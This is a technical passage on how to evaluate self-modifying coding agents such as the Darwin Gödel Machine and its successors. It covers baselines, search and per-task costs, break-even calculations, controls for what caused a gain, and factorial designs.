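| Benchmark (60 tasks each) | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
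|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

Longer prompts could have given the Mendel Gödel Machine more tokens for the same number of operations. Its developers checked and found similar average costs per operation. The times were also close, at 96 hours against 93 on SWE-bench Verified and 40 against 44 on Polyglot. An unequal budget therefore probably doesn't explain the gap.

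Luck is harder to rule out. The gap on SWE-bench Verified is three tasks, less than one standard error. The gap on Polyglot is about nine exercises, more than two standard errors, but the developers acknowledge that cost limited how many separate runs they could report. The systems also divided the 200 evaluations differently. On Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's final agent had attempted only 14 exercises when the search chose it, while the Mendel Gödel Machine's had attempted 35. Some of the difference may come from how well each system tested its top candidates before choosing one.

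The comparison doesn't include a simple baseline. The Mendel Gödel Machine was also tested against the starting agent and two versions of itself, each with one kind of log comparison removed. These tests support the claim that comparing logs helps this kind of search, but they don't show whether either search does better than writing 24 modified agents separately and choosing the best.

That test would fit the same budget. The starting agent would write 24 new versions of itself, each from its original code. Each version would attempt four tasks, for a total of 96 evaluations. The best four would then attempt 26 more tasks each, using the remaining 104. The chosen agent would face the same final test as the other two. If it scored about 78% on Polyglot, producing several versions and keeping a good one would be enough to explain the Huxley-Gödel Machine's gain there.

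### Baselines for a self-modifying agent

1. **Independent modifications.** The unmodified starting agent writes every variant from its own original code, with the same helper model as the main search. It may read the logs of its own failures, but it sees no other variant and no other variant's score. Each request should ask for several improvements at once, because an evolved agent can collect several over its history. A baseline limited to one change per variant would be too easy to beat.

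2. **Conditioned modifications.** The starting agent works in rounds. From the second round on, it also sees three randomly chosen variants that still run and can edit code. If this does as well as the main search, choosing parents by their scores adds nothing at that budget.

3. **Edits to the best variant so far.** The starting agent always modifies the current leader. Because a lucky score could keep a poor leader in place for a long time, the leader needs new scores from time to time.

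4. **The starting agent with more attempts per task.** This spends the money when the agent is used instead of on a search. Majority vote beat most of the searched scaffolds on AIME this way, although coding tasks need some other method of choosing among answers.

The first three should use the same testing stages, rule for picking the final agent and held-out tasks as the main search. Broken variants count towards the budget of the method that produced them. This can matter a great deal, since 38% of the independent programs in Oved and colleagues' data-transfer task returned an error instead of a score.

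If there is money for only one of these searches, independent modifications are the best choice, because one set of variants can stand in for many smaller searches. Suppose researchers have tested n independent variants and c of them are at least as good as the main search's final agent. The chance that a smaller set of k would have included at least one of those is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k variants from n. With 80 variants, of which 6 are good enough, a set of 20 has an 83% chance of including one. Gideoni and colleagues use this formula to estimate how sampling would do at every budget up to $20 without paying for new runs. For agents, c should come from new scores, to avoid selection bias.

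## Counting the cost of the search and of each task

An agent can score higher because it spends more on every task. Comparing searches on equal budgets won't show this, because those budgets cover only the search cost, which researchers pay once, before the final agent exists. Users then pay the inference cost each time they give the agent a task. A cheap search can produce an agent that is expensive to use, and the reverse is also possible.

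### What the DGM's search cost

One run of the DGM on SWE-bench Verified takes about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that it costs about $22,000. Their two controls cost about $10,000 each. One kept the improver fixed, and the other had no archive and always modified the latest working agent.

Testing on SWE-bench Verified cost $350 for 60 tasks, or $5.83 a task. Testing on Polyglot with o3-mini cost $5 for 60 exercises, or about 8 cents each, and Zhang and colleagues give this low price as a reason for including Polyglot.

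Testing probably accounts for most of the $22,000. The search kept 51.3% of its 80 variants, or about 41. If each of those attempted 60 tasks and each discarded variant attempted 10, the tests would have cost about $16,600. The remaining $5,400 would have to cover the longer tests of the leading variants, o1's diagnoses and the self-modifications.

The controls ran for the same number of iterations as the DGM for less than half the money, so each control could have run twice for the price of one DGM run. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference. Fewer of the controls' variants may have reached the longer tests, or the variants may have cost less to run on each task. Zhang and colleagues reply that a method that keeps improving is preferable, even at a higher cost, to one that stagnates. They would need a control that also cost $22,000 and still stagnated to support that reply.

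### Why the final agent costs more to use

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more per task than the starting agent, although some expensive variants did worse than cheaper ones. They don't report the final agent's cost, but its code shows what the money is spent on.

The starting agent makes one attempt at a task, while the final SWE-bench agent normally makes three. After each attempt that changes the project's main code, the final agent runs regression tests to check that the change hasn't broken anything that used to work, and scores the attempt. On the second and third attempts, the prompt includes the earlier solutions and their test results. The agent then submits the highest-scoring solution, and a language model breaks any ties.

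Making three attempts at a task does not necessarily cost exactly three times as much as making one. Better editing tools save money because the agent no longer rewrites whole files, but the longer prompts and extra tests increase the cost. The agent also takes longer to answer because it makes the attempts one after another.

Extra attempts can raise a score even if the agent is no better at programming. If an agent had a 20% chance on every task and its attempts were independent, it would solve 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of tasks at least once in three attempts, which is almost the DGM's final score. The true effect must be much smaller, because agents tend to fail on the same hard tasks each time and can't always recognise their best answer. In six runs on SWE-bench Lite, SWE-agent solved only 32.7% of the tasks at least once, while independent attempts with the same average score would have solved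 69%. Three attempts are unlikely to explain the whole 30-point gain, but they could easily explain several points of it.

Researchers should give the starting agent three attempts at each task, as the final agent has, with the same tests and the same way of choosing among the attempts. This would take little programming, because the starting agent's main file already imported the function for breaking ties and contained instructions for running regression tests, according to the published code changes. Three attempts at each of 200 tasks would cost about $3,500 at Zhang and colleagues' prices. Limiting the final agent to one attempt would also help, by showing how much its better tools contribute without the extra spending.

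### Cost per solved task

An agent with a higher price per task can still be worth it if it solves many more tasks. The simplest way to combine price and performance is to calculate the cost per solved task.

Suppose that an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and that the agent keeps trying until it succeeds. The first attempt is always necessary. With probability 1 − p it fails and the agent is back where it started, so the expected number of attempts is

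N = 1 + (1 − p)N,

which gives N = 1/p. The expected cost of a solution is therefore c/p. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, use this formula to compare language models. If a model never solves a problem, p is zero and the cost is infinite.

The derivation assumes that attempts are independent. If the agent attempts each benchmark task once, c/p is the total cost divided by the number of tasks solved. This doesn't require independence, but it leaves out the cost of solving the tasks the agent failed. Suppose each attempt costs $1, and the agent always solves one task but has only a 10% chance of solving another. Attempting each once costs $2 and solves 1.1 tasks on average, or $1.82 per solved task. Attempting both until they are solved costs $11 on average, or $5.50 per task.

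Erol and colleagues calculate the cost for each problem separately, then cap it at the price of hiring a human expert, since nobody would pay more than that for a model's answer. They also found that two common ways of spending more per question, majority voting and self-refinement (in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer), rarely improved accuracy enough to justify their cost. Those results are a good reason to check whether three attempts at a bug fix are worthwhile, but they don't settle it, because they come from questions with short answers.

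### When a search pays for itself

If the final agent has a lower cost per solved task than the starting agent, enough use will repay the search. Let S be the search cost, c₀ and p₀ the starting agent's cost per task and success rate, and c₁ and p₁ the final agent's. The search breaks even after

S / (c₀/p₀ − c₁/p₁)

solved tasks.

The DGM's starting agent solves 20% of tasks, and its final agent solves 50%. If they cost $5.83 and $8 per attempted task, respectively, each solved task costs about $29 ($5.83/0.20) with the starting agent and $16 ($8/0.50) with the final one. At a saving of about $13 per solved task, the final agent would have to solve roughly 1,700 tasks, out of 3,300 attempted, to recover the $22,000 cost of the search.

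The $8 is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Final agent's cost per task | Cost per solved task | Saving per solved task | Solved tasks needed to repay $22,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.83 | $11.67 | $17.50 | about 1,260 |
| $8.00 | $16.00 | $13.17 | about 1,670 |
| $12.00 | $24.00 | $5.17 | about 4,260 |
| $17.50 | $35.00 | none | never |

The last row shows what the final agent would cost if each of its three attempts cost as much as one attempt by the starting agent. Its success rate is 2.5 times as high, so it saves money only if its cost per task is less than 2.5 times as high. In general, c₁/c₀ has to be smaller than p₁/p₀. If the starting agent is already strong, the cost per task can rise much less. Live-SWE-agent solved 75.4% of tasks and mini-SWE-agent solved 70.6%, so Live-SWE-agent can cost only 7% more per task before it costs more per solved task.

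The calculation also assumes that users can recognise a successful attempt at no cost. A benchmark has a grader for this, but a company that receives a bug fix usually needs someone to review it. If each review costs $20, the starting agent costs ($5.83 + $20)/0.20 ≈ $129 per accepted fix, and the final agent costs ($8 + $20)/0.50 = $56. The search would then pay for itself after only about 300 accepted fixes. Expensive reviews favour the more accurate agent because they make each failed attempt more expensive. If reviewers miss some bad fixes, the cost should also include the damage those fixes do.

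The formula also holds only if prices stay the same and the success rates apply to the user's own tasks, which is another reason to take those rates from held-out tasks. It gives no extra weight to solving a task that the starting agent could never solve, although that may be the main reason for wanting a better agent.

The most doubtful assumption is that users would otherwise keep the starting agent. OpenHands was free to download and did about as well as the DGM's final agent. If OpenHands also cost no more per task, someone who ran the DGM to get a coding agent would never recover the $22,000 spent on the search.

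### What simple retries achieved on HumanEval

The argument for reporting cost beside accuracy goes back to *AI Agents That Matter*, a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues. They examined agents reported to have top scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. These included LDB, which runs its code step by step to find errors; Reflexion, which writes comments on its failures before trying again; and LATS, which explores many possible solutions as branches of a tree.

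Kapoor and colleagues compared them with three simple methods that use the example tests supplied with each problem. "Retry" asks the same model again, for up to five attempts, if the code fails those tests. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature, so that later attempts differ more from the first. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure. The table gives averages over five runs. All the agents used GPT-4 except escalation, which used it only after the other models had failed. The final column is calculated from the other two.

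| Agent | Problems solved | Cost of all 164 problems | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 | 93 cents |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 | 2.7 cents |
| LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 | 4.2 cents |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 | 1.3 cents |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 | 1.7 cents |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 | 1.6 cents |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 | 0.2 cents |

Warming did about as well as LDB for less than half the money. LATS cost more than 50 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared a new HumanEval agent with any of these three methods. As a result, researchers had credited planning and reflection with gains that a few extra attempts could match.

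It's unclear how far this applies to agents like the DGM. An agent can use HumanEval's example tests to decide when to stop, but a bug report rarely comes with a test for the bug. Kapoor and colleagues also say that elaborate methods may be useful on harder benchmarks such as SWE-bench. Still, the HumanEval results show why a rise in accuracy is poor evidence of a better design if the new agent also makes more attempts.

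### Searches that repaid their cost and searches that didn't

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) measured break-even points for a related kind of search in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*. They had a fixed language model write agents that answered questions by calling a model, then compared the best of these with the best of seven agents designed by people. The four question sets covered reading comprehension (DROP), general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics in several languages (MGSM) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

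The model generated agents in three ways. In cumulative search, it received every earlier design. In evolutionary search, it received only the seven best so far. In parallel search, it received only the seven designs made by humans, so it could not build on its own earlier work. The table shows the average test score of the chosen agent over three runs.

| Questions | Best human design | Cumulative | Parallel | Evolutionary |
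|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |

Parallel search broke even on DROP and MMLU after about 15,000 questions. No other combination of method and question set broke even at any scale, because the agents designed by search generally cost more per question than those designed by people. Parallel search produced cheaper agents on average than the other search methods, which helps explain why it was the only one that saved money, even though evolutionary search scored slightly higher on DROP.

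The mathematics results are the most surprising, because the largest gains in accuracy never recovered the cost of the search. Parallel search raised the score from 38.4 to 51.8, an increase of about 35%. The new agent must have cost over 35% more per question, because otherwise it would have been cheaper per correct answer and eventually recovered the cost of the search.

These figures come from questions that cost little to answer and agents that did not modify themselves, so 15,000 isn't a prediction for coding agents. El and colleagues also warn that their analysis works best where answers are easy to check and rests on only three runs.

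A search is more likely to pay for itself if it tries to reduce the inference cost. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues adjusted an agent that finds the Wikipedia articles needed to answer a question. They searched for combinations of examples and settings in the prompt that were both accurate and short. With GPT-3.5, this cut the cost per question by 53% compared with a standard way of choosing examples, and accuracy stayed about the same. The search cost less than $3, which the savings covered after about 1,350 questions.

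The DGM's rule for choosing parents ignores cost, so a variant that tripled its spending for a few extra points would look like an improvement. SICA's rule for choosing the best agent did include cost and speed.

### The accuracy-cost frontier

Choosing an agent requires knowing its accuracy as well as its cost per solved task. Of the methods in the HumanEval table, escalation had by far the lowest cost per solved problem, but someone who needs more than 85% of the problems solved would choose another method. A graph of accuracy against cost shows both. An agent is on the accuracy-cost frontier if no other agent is more accurate for the same money or less.

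The frontier also includes mixtures of agents. If a user sends a random 56% of the HumanEval problems to warming and the rest to escalation, the mixture solves 89.6% of the problems on average, the same as a single attempt by GPT-4, but costs $1.49 instead of $1.93. A single GPT-4 attempt is therefore not on the frontier, even though neither warming nor escalation alone beats it on both accuracy and cost.

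Researchers should first draw the frontier of accuracy against cost for the starting agent, using one, three and five attempts per task and perhaps a cheaper and a more expensive model, and then plot the final agent on the same graph. If the final agent lies above the frontier, the search has found a way to get more accuracy for the same money. If it lies on the frontier, users could have had the same accuracy at the same price by giving the starting agent more attempts.

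More recently, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. The most expensive model was on the frontier on only one benchmark, and on average fewer than a third of the models were on it. They also compared several models at lower and higher reasoning settings, which control how much a model writes to itself before answering. The higher setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

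The scaffold also had a large effect on cost. On a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, an agent running on GPT-5 cost $171 and another running on Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Part of the difference in cost comes from the models, so comparisons with the same model give clearer evidence. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, a scaffold written for software engineering beat a general-purpose one with 11 of 12 models and settings. Across two benchmarks, however, the general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons. A search that adapts an agent to one kind of task may therefore raise both its accuracy and its cost.

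### Why tokens and dollars both matter

Dollar costs measure what users pay, but prices change. The leaderboard team note that the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release. They also found that the choice of unit affects which models look efficient. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier on three of eight benchmarks when they counted tokens, but on only one when they counted dollars, because each of its tokens cost far more than GPT-5's.

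A report should give both token counts and dollar costs so that readers can recalculate the cost at current prices, as Kapoor and colleagues recommended in 2024. Dollar figures alone go out of date when prices change, and token counts alone don't show whether the model was cheap or expensive. Input and output tokens need separate totals because output tokens cost several times as much. In a system like the DGM, each model also needs its own totals, since o1 wrote the diagnoses and Claude did most of the other work. The report should also state the date of the prices.

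Zhang and colleagues expect methods like theirs to cost less as models improve and computing gets cheaper, and they point out that training language models was also very expensive at first. This is a good argument about future searches, but falling prices make it harder to recover money already spent. If prices fell by 80% just after a $22,000 search, the saving in the $8 example would shrink from about $13 per solved task to $2.63, and repaying the search would take about 8,400 solved tasks instead of 1,700. A group that waited could run the same search for $4,400, so falling prices are a reason to wait unless the group needs the improved agent at once.

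### The comparison with human labour

Zhang and colleagues also argue for comparing the $22,000 with the cost of employing people. Companies with full-time researchers and engineers built many of the leading agents on the SWE-bench leaderboard, while the DGM improved its agent without human intervention during the search.

It is reasonable to compare the cost of the DGM's search with the cost of an engineer's work, but nobody has published the figures needed to do so. At an assumed $100 an hour, $22,000 would pay for 220 hours of an engineer's time. That is probably too little time to build a leading agent from scratch, but it is far more than an engineer would need to add string replacement, line-by-line viewing and a retry loop to an agent that already works. The DGM also needed people to write the starting agent, the search rules and the prompts for o1, and to read the logs afterwards.

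The cost also depends on who is paying, since a new user can have OpenHands for free now that its developers have done the work. The argument about labour is strongest for kinds of work where no good public agent exists and the alternative to a search is to hire someone. A direct test would give an engineer the same starting agent, the same search tasks and $22,000 to cover both wages and model use, then compare the engineer's agent with the one the search produced on held-out tasks.

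### Keeping the accounts

A comparison needs separate totals for the search and for each task, and a third total for running the experiment itself.

| Spending | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Writing and scoring variants, including broken ones | Search |
| Diagnoses by a helper model | Search |
| Earlier searches that failed or had to restart | Search |
| Extra attempts, regression tests and tie-breaks on each task | Inference |
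| Human review of each answer | Inference |
| Controls and the final test on held-out tasks | The experiment |

Users of the finished agent don't need to repeat the experiment, so its cost doesn't belong in the break-even calculation, but other researchers need to know the cost. By Zhang and colleagues' estimates, the DGM's SWE-bench run and its two controls cost about $42,000 in total.

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, show how to report inference cost in more detail. They tested agents on computer-security tasks, including 39 hacking challenges, and stopped any attempt that went over a set budget. They used the saved results to calculate success rates under lower limits, counting a challenge as solved only if the agent had solved it for less than the limit. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of the challenges with a limit of $0.80 and 86.4% with one of $2.10. Researchers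 can do the same with the starting and final agents' logs, without paying for new runs.

Kassianik and colleagues also list what their totals leave out, including servers, storage and the time people spend reviewing results. Their figures show why cost per solved task should always appear beside the success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solved challenge of any model they tested, but it solved only 9.4% of the challenges. It refused to attempt most of them, and the refusals cost almost nothing.

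In the same results, the published cost per solved challenge seems to be about three times too high. Each model attempted the challenges three times, and the figure appears to divide the cost of all three passes by the average number of challenges solved in one. With a limit of $2.10 per attempt, one pass through 39 challenges should cost no more than about $82, but the total for Claude Opus 4.8 is $94.58. This error wouldn't affect the ranking of the models, but any break-even point calculated from those figures would be wrong.

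## Finding out what caused the gain

A gain can be real, repeatable and worth the resources spent on it even if the agent did little to cause it. A helper model, human advice or the search itself could produce a better final agent without making the agent better at modifying itself.

### A control for each cause

Researchers can test a possible cause by repeating the search without it and changing nothing else.

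| Possible cause | Control |
|---|---|
| The agent's progress as an improver | The starting agent writes every change (the fixed-improver control) |
| A helper model | The tested model does the helper's work |
| Advice from people | A minimal prompt replaces the expert one |
| Search alone | The starting agent writes every variant from its own original code and never sees the others |

To test whether the helper model, o1, caused the gain, researchers should have the tested model write the diagnoses instead, from the same logs and in the same format. If they only remove o1, the agent loses both the stronger model and the diagnoses, so either loss could explain a lower score. Researchers can also give each parent agent a diagnosis of another agent's failure as a placebo. If the search does just as well, the advice helps because it is generally sound, not because it identifies what went wrong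 in that parent.

### The DGM's controls

Besides the controls with a fixed improver and with no archive, Zhang and colleagues ran a greedy search. It kept the archive but always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent, as SICA does.

| Search | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 search exercises) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed improver | 39.0% | 28.0% |
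| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Greedy choice of parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

With a fixed improver, the score still rose by 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so that much of the gain did not require a self-modified improver. The remaining 11 and 10 points, respectively, are the best available estimate of what the agent's own progress added.

The estimate is rough because each control seems to have had only one run. If the final scores of repeated searches had a standard deviation of 5 points, two equally good methods would differ by 11 points or more about 12% of the time.

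The DGM's run also cost more than twice as much as the fixed-improver run, but self-modification may have caused some of the extra spending by producing more working variants to test. In the DGM's run, 41 of 80 variants (51.3%) could still edit code, compared with 26 of 80 (32.5%) in the fixed-improver run. Comparing the runs at the same number of iterations tests whether self-modification helps per attempt, but testing whether it is worth the money requires giving both runs the same budget.

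The share of working variants reflects the mechanism more directly than the final score does, because an improver that can replace a single passage should break fewer files than one that has to overwrite whole files. The difference in this share is about 2.4 standard errors if the variants are independent, but they are not fully independent because many share ancestors.

One could extend the control by running the fixed improver until it has produced 41 working variants. At the improver's current success rate, this would take about 126 iterations and cost roughly $16,000, still less than the DGM's run. If its best agent then reached 50%, the fixed improver was breaking more agents than the DGM but writing equally good changes when it succeeded.

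Removing the archive cut the gain on SWE-bench from 30 points to 3, and removing self-modification cut it to 19. These losses of 27 and 11 points add up to 38, more than the whole gain, so they can't be shares of it. They overlap because some of the gain required both parts.

The search with no archive is also a weak baseline, because it continues from the latest working agent even if that agent is much worse than its parent. The greedy search can return to its best agent, and this alone recovered about 17 of the 27 points lost on SWE-bench. Spreading the modifications over many parents added the remaining 10 points there and 8 on Polyglot, though this again rests on what appear to be single runs.

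### Help from o1 and from people

The DGM paper describes each parent as analysing its own logs and proposing the next feature, but the appendix explains that o1 does this work. Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because it reasoned better than the other models they had. They say that nothing fundamental prevents the agent from diagnosing itself, which is plausible, but they report no search in which it did.

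Besides the rules for the archive and for choosing parents, people wrote the prompt for o1, which explains how the agent's code is organised and gives design advice. It warns against workflows that force the agent to use a particular tool, says that unusual tools may need explicit instructions, and forbids a kind of loop that could run forever. The Polyglot version also warns against badly formatted tool descriptions. One of its examples is called `edit_line_ranges`, which hints at the kind of editing tool the starting agent lacked.

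The fixed-improver control doesn't remove any of this help, because both searches have it. The 19 points on SWE-bench therefore combine the effects of o1's advice, the researchers' advice, the search and the starting agent's own skill.

A later experiment by the DGM's first author and a mostly new team gives some idea of how much human advice can matter. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the code that solves tasks and the code that writes modifications into one program, and lets the agent rewrite both. It also tests the original DGM on two kinds of task outside ordinary coding. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In robot training, it writes the reward function from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move. The table gives median scores on held-out tasks over five runs of each search.

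| Search | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM with its coding prompt | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with instructions adapted by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents with a self-modified improver | 0.710 | 0.372 |

When people adapted the DGM's instructions to the new tasks, its median score on paper review rose from 0 to 0.590. The DGM's search worked on these tasks only with this human contribution. Without such adaptation, the hyperagents scored slightly higher than the adapted DGM, but the difference was not statistically significant.

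This is also a better fixed-improver control than the DGM's, because both sides have five runs. But the 0.0 scores on paper review exaggerate the difference. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and in the median run the fixed improver never scored above zero in 100 iterations. If acceptances and rejections were about equally common, an agent that guessed at random in the right format would score around 0.5, so much of the rise to 0.710 may have come from fixing the format.

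*Hyperagents* reports p < 0.05 for both comparisons, using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With five pairs of runs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625, so the test must have been one-sided or used more than five pairs. The 95% intervals of the two searches don't overlap on either task, so the conclusion probably holds anyway.

Without instructions written specially for coding, the hyperagents' score on the 50 Polyglot search exercises rose from 14.0% to a median of 34.0%, close to the DGM's 38.0%. A gain of about this size therefore doesn't require the researchers' coding advice, although that advice may have made the DGM's gain quicker or more reliable.

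### Improvements that only one model needed

Testing the final scaffold with other models helps show whether the search improved the agent's general methods or repaired a problem that one model had. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the DGM's changes raised o3-mini's score by 16.5 points but raised the two Claude models' scores by only about one point each. The difference between o3-mini's gain and the Claude models' average gain is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be noise.

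The agent from the SWE-bench search, which had evolved with Claude, did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent that had evolved there with o3-mini, so the gain need not have come from tuning the scaffold to o3-mini's quirks. A simpler explanation is that the starting scaffold handicapped o3-mini on these exercises and hardly affected Claude, so almost any competent repair would help o3-mini but not Claude.

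That makes the fixed-improver result on Polyglot puzzling. Claude wrote the changes in that search, using the evolving scaffold. If the final scaffold made Claude only about one point better at Polyglot, it is hard to see why it would make Claude a much better improver, yet the DGM finished 10 points ahead of the control. Better tools may have helped Claude modify agents without raising its Polyglot score, because modifying an agent means editing several connected files, which is more like SWE-bench than like Polyglot's short exercises. Alternatively, the control's single run may have been unlucky. The SWE-bench result isn't puzzling in this way, because the changes greatly improved Claude's own score on that benchmark.

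Comparisons with other agents can't replace this test. Wang and colleagues switched the agent from their largest search to GPT-5 and compared its 57% on SWE-bench Lite with 56.7% for the best SWE-agent entry. Only the starting agent's score with GPT-5 would show how much of the improvement survived the switch. Similarly, *Mendel Gödel Machine* reports 96.9% on Polyglot after moving a scaffold evolved with a Qwen model to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but only the starting scaffold's score with DeepSeek-V4-Pro would show how much of that improvement survived.

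### Which model improves and which one solves

An agent can edit its code with one language model and solve tasks with another. In the DGM's Polyglot search, o3-mini solved the exercises but never edited the agent's code.

| Search | Model that writes the changes | Model that solves the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DGM, SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) |
| DGM, Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | o3-mini |
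| Huxley-Gödel Machine, 60 SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, Polyglot | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
| Group-Evolving Agents | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5 |

Wang and colleagues reran the DGM and SICA with the same pairs of models, so their comparison of the three search methods is fair in this respect. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, all three started at 40%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the DGM 53.3% and SICA 50.0%, although SICA stopped early because its prompts repeatedly exceeded the model's context window.

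In all three cases, a stronger model improved a weaker model's scaffold. This can be very useful, since a company could pay for GPT-5 during the search and then run the cheaper model every day, but it isn't evidence that GPT-5 mini can improve itself. Testing that would require GPT-5 mini to write the changes too. Weng and colleagues used one model at a time for both jobs, but they kept o1 as the diagnosing model throughout and did not include a fixed-improver control among their baselines.

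Some systems are easier to classify by their programs than by their models. Zhang and colleagues describe STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer (2024), as a separate improver that generates other agents and changes based on how good their solutions are, and the Gödel Agent (2024) as a single system that both solves tasks and modifies itself. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), SICA requires the agent that writes the changes to be the same one tested on the benchmark. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes two sub-agents within that agent, one that studies the archive and proposes an improvement and another that carries it out.

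The same program can write changes and solve tasks but use a different model for each, as in the DGM's Polyglot search. Anyone publishing a claim should state which model diagnosed failures, which wrote the changes and which solved the tasks.

### Testing the causes together

Removing one cause at a time can mislead when the causes affect each other. *Mendel Gödel Machine* includes a simple model of why they might. For a modification to work, the diagnosis has to point to a real fault and the improver has to repair it, so the chance of success is

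p = s × d,

where d is the chance that the suspected part is really faulty and s is the chance that the improver repairs it if so. In the simulations built on this model, every kind of edit costs the same and only the quality of the evidence differs. Better evidence leads to faster progress, although the simulations assume that the evidence is better and don't test whether it is.

Under the formula, a helper model can also change the value of self-modification. If a better improver raises s from 0.3 to 0.6, the chance of a successful change rises by 6 percentage points (from 6% to 12%) when diagnoses are poor (d = 0.2), and by 18 points (from 18% to 36%) when they are good (d = 0.6). Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

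A factorial design reveals interactions between factors by running every combination of them. Here the improver is fixed or self-modified, the helper is the tested model or a stronger one, and the prompt is minimal or expert, which gives eight kinds of search. In the table below, the bottom row contains the DGM's real SWE-bench scores, and the other six scores are hypothetical.

| Helper | Prompt | Fixed improver | Self-modified improver | Difference in points |
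|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | Minimal | 26% | 28% | 2 |
| Tested model | Expert | 32% | 36% | 4 |
| Stronger model | Minimal | 33% | 39% | 6 |
| Stronger model | Expert | 39% | 50% | 11 |

If the real results looked like this, self-modification would add 11 points with all the outside help and only 2 without it. Researchers who ran only the bottom row would expect far too much from an agent working alone. The interaction could also be reversed, because a very good helper might give instructions so exact that even the starting agent could carry them out. Self-modification would then matter most without a helper.

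Factorial designs also use runs efficiently, because every run counts in every comparison. With two runs of each of the eight combinations, you can estimate the average effect of self-modification by comparing the eight runs that have it with the eight that don't. If scores from repeated runs of the same search have a standard deviation of 3 points, that estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points. Dividing the same 16 runs among the full search and three versions, each with a different part removed, gives only four runs of each and a standard error of 2.1 points.

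Interactions are harder to measure. In this design, the standard error for an interaction between two factors would be 3 points, so the interaction would need to be about 6 points or more to distinguish it from noise. The report should give all eight results, because an average can hide an interaction.

Sixteen searches on SWE-bench would cost between $160,000 and $350,000 at the DGM's prices. On Polyglot with o3-mini, it costs $400 to test the 80 variants in one search on 60 exercises each, so testing for all 16 searches would cost about $6,400, plus the cost of diagnoses and modifications. A group that can't afford eight combinations should keep the prompt fixed and vary only the improver and the helper.

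### Removing parts from the finished agent

An experiment that takes less compute is to switch off the finished agent's features one at a time. This shows which features the agent now depends on, but not where they came from. If the DGM's agent lost 10 points without string replacement, the tool would clearly matter, but o1 might have suggested it, and a fixed improver might have written it just as well.

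Removing one feature at a time can fail to show how much the features matter. If an agent has two tools that can do the same job, removing either one doesn't hurt performance because the other takes over, though removing both might hurt it severely. A change can also matter only because a later change built on it.

Adding up the gains in the order they occurred doesn't solve this. Weng and colleagues report that in their best agent's history, a change to its test logic added 22 points, while three successive versions of some new editing tools added 1, 5 and 2 points. The later versions may have needed the first, so its 1 point could understate its value. Each figure also includes luck, since the search favoured modifications that happened to score well.

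### Do later agents write better changes?

The DGM's designers assume that an agent that is better at programming is also better at improving itself. Wang and colleagues tested this on finished searches by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. With the DGM's measure of performance, the correlation was 0.41 on SWE-bench and 0.36 on Polyglot, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. They conclude that a high score is a poor guide to an agent's potential.

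Some of that weakness must come from noise in the scores. We should also expect a positive correlation even if skill at improving never changes, because children inherit their parent's code. A good parent will tend to have good descendants whoever writes the modifications. To separate the effect of inheritance from that of skill at improving, researchers have to give different improvers the same parent.

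Weng and colleagues came close to this when they planted bugs in five agents and counted the iterations needed to repair them. Their method took 1.4 iterations on average, compared with 5.0 for the DGM. But it gave the faulty agent the records of a healthy one. The result is therefore good evidence that shared information speeds up repairs, but little evidence on whether later agents are better at making them.

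*Hyperagents* more directly measures how well an improver can improve agents, using a score called improvement@k. Researchers freeze the improver and let it produce up to k new agents from a given starting agent and its descendants. They pick the new agent that does best on validation tasks, and the score is that agent's gain over the starting agent on test tasks. The experiments used k = 50 and had agents grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, a kind of task that the earlier searches had not used.

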